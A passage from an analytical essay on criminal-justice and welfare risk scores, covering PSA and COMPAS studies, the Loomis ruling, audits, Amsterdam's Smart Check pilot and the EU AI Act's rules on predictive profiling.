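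In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. They could not observe how people who received cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature, so they calculated the range of results that the PSA could have achieved alone. The PSA did worse than judges at predicting who would miss court or commit a violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail too often. It did so in 36% of cases, while judges imposed cash bail in about 25%.

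The tools in these two studies were very different. Kleinberg's team trained a flexible algorithm for research, whereas the PSA is a simple points system that many courts can use. A court that wants to know whether a score would improve on its own judges' decisions has to test that particular score.

### Whether judges follow the scores

Seeing the PSA's recommendation had little effect on judges in Dane County. Their decisions matched it in 70% of cases when they hadn't seen it and in about 76% when they had. Krishna Gummadi, whose explanation of the COMPAS dispute Spielkamp relied on, co-wrote a 2019 laboratory study with a similar result. Participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after receiving an algorithm's advice.

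Virginia provides evidence over a longer period, having introduced a risk score at sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied its use in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Doleac had cited the hungry judges in 2017 when she argued for algorithms in court, but the Virginia findings are much less encouraging. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) recounts that judges changed their sentencing at first but later relied on the score less.

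Some of the judges' departures from the score were probably deliberate. Judges were more lenient with young defendants than the score recommended, even though young people are more likely to reoffend. A judge may know this and still think a 19-year-old less blameworthy than a 40-year-old. Judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than the recommendations implied, which is harder to defend. Judges could therefore bring racial bias back in even if the score had none.

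Judges can also improve on a score by overriding it. In a 2025 study of 62 bail judges, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release people when a case involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. With so few judges, the finding is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to require judges to follow the score.

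### Effects on jail, crime and racial gaps

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. In Dane County, judges imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the PSA and 25.6% with it. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judges' decisions were mistaken. In an earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences either. They did find hints that the PSA made judges more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

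Both analyses used interim data, and cash bail is an imperfect measure of detention because some defendants pay it and go home. In January 2020, before complete data were available, Dane County began supplying the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody.

In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the score reduced reoffending. They estimated that if judges had always followed its recommendations, fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter. Reoffending would have risen slightly, and young defendants' sentences would have become longer relative to those of older defendants. This partly supports the hope of Flores and his colleagues, but the estimate assumes that people in prison, if released, would have behaved like released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for choosing whom to imprison, reoffending would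 have risen more.

Studies that compare courts before and after they adopt a score look more favourable to risk scores. Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies in 2019 and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower and the odds of reoffending 15% lower with risk assessment. They rated the evidence as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Spencer Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles in 2024 and found little evidence that the tools affected racial groups differently, but they also noted a shortage of good studies.

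Courts often adopt a risk score as part of a larger reform, which makes the score's own effect hard to isolate. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, introduced the PSA in 2014 and also trained its judges and magistrates in the standards for pretrial release. The research organisation MDRC examined more than 60,000 cases there and measured the combined effect of the PSA and related policy changes. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release* reports that courts used money bail less and released more people on their own recognizance, with no increase in missed hearings or new crime. Arnold Ventures designed the PSA, so it has an interest in the result.

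The same problem affects a newer report on New Orleans and Lucas County, Ohio, which the Center for Justice Innovation's *Less Jail, More Safety?* (2026) presents as evidence that using jail less can strengthen public safety. The reforms included a risk score, but they also sent people to community treatment instead of jail, which a county can do without a score.

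## Who should inspect risk scores and set their priorities

A risk score that helps judges in one court may not help in another, so someone has to check how each score performs where officials use it. Northpointe wanted courts to judge COMPAS by studies of its accuracy, without seeing the formula. Spielkamp wanted the public to oversee such scores and society to set their priorities. Many European campaigners, including his own organisation, now want governments to ban them from criminal justice.

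### The trade secret in Wisconsin

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin convict in Spielkamp's essay, had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

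Loomis argued that he could not contest a score without knowing how the program weighed his answers, which Northpointe treated as a trade secret. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, which listed 21 questions and answers about matters such as his 12 previous arrests. The justices reasoned that he could correct any errors in the answers and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

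They also cited validation studies, which compare scores with what people later did, but endorsed none of them. New York had found the program's accuracy satisfactory. In 2007, researchers in California reported no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners. A second California study, in 2010, found the general score acceptable but not the violence score. Wisconsin had not yet completed its own study.

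Northpointe has reasonable grounds for keeping its formula secret. A court can use later records to check whether people with high scores reoffend more often, without seeing the formula, and publishing the formula would give it to competitors. But a validation study measures how a score performs across thousands of people, so a defendant cannot learn from it why he received an 8.

The secrecy also kept the justices from determining how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that the program counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each man's result with those of other men. Neither side could prove its claim, but the court still held that using gender made the scores more accurate.

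Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who wrote a separate opinion, cited a 2014 study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests did as well as COMPAS. If that holds generally, courts could replace COMPAS's secret formula with a public one and lose little accuracy.

The ruling allows Wisconsin judges to use COMPAS to help divert low-risk offenders from prison or to set the terms of probation. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it cannot be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Judges must give reasons for the sentence other than the score. Any report containing a score must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies suggest they rate too many minority offenders as high risk, that nobody has validated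 them for Wisconsin, and that Northpointe did not develop them for sentencing.

A higher court would struggle to enforce these conditions. Loomis's judge had named the risk assessment as a reason for refusing probation, but said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. The justices accepted this, though almost any judge could say the same. A judge who reads the warnings learns to be careful with a score but not how far to discount it.

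Abrahamson thought the court had not understood COMPAS. The justices repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet they had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it.

The company announced the decision as *Wisconsin vs. Loomis: Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing*. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack had described it more narrowly, writing that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it. On 26 June 2017, two weeks after Spielkamp's essay appeared, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal. That left the Wisconsin rules in place, but because such a refusal is not a ruling on the merits, the constitutional question remained open in the rest of the country.

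### What an outside audit can find

An outside audit is done by people independent of both the maker and the user of a system. ProPublica's audit needed only scores and later arrest records. These are enough to test either side's measure of fairness and to let other researchers check the work.

Scores and outcomes alone rarely show why the groups differ. To find out, an auditor needs the model, or at least permission to run it. With that access, an auditor could probably have settled the argument over gender in Loomis's case in minutes by entering his answers twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and comparing the results. The data used to build a model may show that it was trained on biased decisions. Officials' records show whether they follow the model and how they decided before they had it.

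An audit can uncover a problem without anyone having to fix it. ProPublica published its findings seven weeks before the Wisconsin ruling. The justices cited them, noted that Northpointe disputed them, and required a warning. A Dutch investigation had a larger effect. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, a welfare-fraud algorithm in Rotterdam ranked people partly on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers from migrant backgrounds. The city eventually suspended the algorithm.

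Research suggests that ProPublica's experience is common. In *AI auditing* (2024), Abeba Birhane and colleagues reviewed audits by academics, journalists, regulators and others and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Laws that require audits can also fall short. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and publish the results. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found audit reports from only 18. Employers have wide discretion over whether the law covers their software, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

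### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam gave outsiders far more access than Northpointe did. Between 2019 and 2023 the city developed Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Like a criminal risk score, it used records of past cases to identify people for officials to suspect. The city gave MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw several versions of the model and data on real applicants. Their account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

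The city wanted to bother fewer people, because more than half of its investigations of applicants found nothing wrong and each one could delay money that someone badly needed. Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

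Officials consulted the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved. They also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of 15 that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Its members persuaded the city to use fewer facts and to drop age, but after three meetings they still opposed the project. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They also called it disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

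The first tests went badly. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team then changed how much each past case counted in the training data. Where investigators had found meaningful errors, they gave less weight to cases involving non-Western applicants and more to those involving Western ones. This removed the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in tests, but a different bias appeared when the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications:

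| | Applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers without the model | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, tested in 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals and men |
| Adjusted model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch nationals and women |

The pilot also flagged more applicants than the city intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. In November 2023 the city ended the project, which cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

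Access to the model and its data let the reporters confirm the bias in the first version and the effect of the adjustment. They also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag people with children, which the city later said it had not checked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could treat migrants fairly as a group and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. No audit can test every combination, so someone has to choose which groups to test. The pilot also showed that a model can pass a test on old cases and fail on new ones, which is a reason to keep auditing after officials start to use it.

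Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uneasy about the decision to stop it because it sent applicants back to caseworkers who were also biased. Amsterdam promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but postponed it several times. Spielkamp had worried that people would reject software for a fault and keep a human process with the same fault. The loss was small in this case because the model had done no better than the caseworkers, but the city would never have measured the caseworkers' bias if it had not tried to replace them.

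### Whether the public should choose the measure

Amsterdam's officials chose the definition of fairness. They wanted wrongful investigations to fall equally on different groups, which is close to ProPublica's measure. The elected city council did not hear about Smart Check until March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote. She thought the city had followed many protocols without first deciding what bias is or when profiling is justified, which she considered political questions.

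Amsterdam therefore did not try Spielkamp's proposal, since it asked for many opinions but let nobody outside the administration decide. Its experience still shows a difficulty with his idea, because asking what society wants such systems to prioritise assumes that society wants them. The Participation Council wanted no algorithm at all, rather than one measure of fairness over another, and a public that can choose only between settings cannot reject the algorithm.

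The sociologist Marc Mölders raises a more basic doubt, about whether the public is interested in these questions at all. The benefit recipients in Amsterdam clearly were, but they had an obvious stake, whereas most voters will never receive a COMPAS score. Voters who do take an interest may care more about being robbed by someone a judge released than about a stranger spending a month in jail for no good reason. Leaving the choice to "the broader society" therefore does not by itself protect the people whom the software scores, because a majority could choose a strict cut-off whose harms fall almost entirely on other people, many of them poor or black.

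In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), Reuben Binns argues that institutions should justify their algorithms by standards that all reasonable people could accept, despite their different moral views. A county could not defend its cut-off just by citing a poll. It would need reasons that a defendant could also accept, such as evidence that people above the cut-off commit enough serious crime to justify detaining them. This improves on Spielkamp's proposal because it limits what the majority may impose. It does not settle the COMPAS dispute, since reasonable people defend both equal error rates and equally reliable labels. Someone must still choose between them, preferably a legislature that publishes its reasons.

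### The case for a ban

On 1 March 2022 AlgorithmWatch and dozens of other organisations signed *Civil Society Calls on the EU to Prohibit Predictive and Profiling AI*. They asked the European Union to ban systems that predict crime or assess people's risk of offending, including those that courts and probation services use. Such a ban would cover COMPAS-style scores.

The signatories argued that police and court records reflect discrimination so deeply ingrained that "all such systems will reinforce such outcomes". They also argued that profiling people as criminals before they have done anything violates the presumption of innocence, and that commercial secrecy prevents proper scrutiny. The legal charity Fair Trials helped organise the campaign. Griff Ferris, who works there, said in the charity's *AI Act* that prohibition was "the only way to protect people". Amnesty International, whose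 technology programme also signed, was still calling for a ban in June 2026.

The claim about discrimination is too sweeping. Risk scores in American courts have mostly had small effects, and Kleinberg's simulation suggested that a well-built score could reduce racial disparities. The argument from innocence does not depend on such findings, and it is strong when police single out someone they have no reason to suspect. It is weaker for bail and sentencing, because a judge setting bail has to guess what the defendant will do with or without a score, and a person awaiting sentence has already been convicted. Campaigners can reply that a defendant can challenge a judge's reasons in open court, whereas Loomis could not challenge a formula that nobody would show him. This is a good objection to secret scores, but publishing the formula would largely answer it.

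In his 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review, Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch's director, feared an undeserved backlash and proposed more oversight instead. AlgorithmWatch later went further in a paper it helped draft with European Digital Rights (EDRi) and other groups. EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments* argues that oversight could not be enough: "No number of safeguards, short of a full statutory prohibition", would prevent the harms.

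The group also describes COMPAS differently now. Its undated explainer *Algorithmic Policing* says the program "showed inherent bias against black individuals" and gives ProPublica's finding about false positives, but omits Northpointe's answer, which Spielkamp had taken care to explain. Some of the explainer's evidence against prediction concerns very different tools. For example, German police found that only 277 of about 94,000 automatic matches from airline passenger records were correct. That failure is alarming, but it is weak evidence about COMPAS, whose higher-risk label was right more than half the time in Broward County.

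These documents show a change in the organisation's position, but not a personal retraction by Spielkamp. Organisations, not individuals, signed the call, and his essay was about American courts, where he hoped that scores might reduce an exceptionally large prison population. He has been consistent on responsibility. In his 2026 commentary *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* ("artificial intelligence is not a natural event"), he objects to talk of AI escaping control as if no one were in charge of it. He writes that nobody would blame a nuclear weapon for a nuclear war, and that the people and companies behind AI systems should answer for what those systems do. AlgorithmWatch's manifesto had made the same point about the creators of decision-making software.

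### The rules in the European Union

The campaigners won only part of what they wanted. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *Recital 42*, which explains the ban's purpose, lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics.

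The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, the ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts. Other tools for estimating the risk of offending or reoffending are legal but count as "high-risk" in the Act's 2024 text. A program like COMPAS, which draws on criminal records and advises a judge, would probably fall into that category.

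Makers of high-risk systems will have to meet requirements before selling them to the police, and the authorities that use the systems will have to assess their effects on fundamental rights. This is closer to the oversight that Spielkamp asked for in 2017 than to the prohibition that AlgorithmWatch sought in 2022. But the Act does not prescribe a measure of fairness, so the choice between ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's remains unsettled in Europe too.

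These rules do not yet apply to risk scores. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, most of which are still unfinished. Until December 2027, European police can use a high-risk score without meeting the Act's requirements for it, although an older EU directive already forbids them to leave a decision about a person entirely to automated processing.
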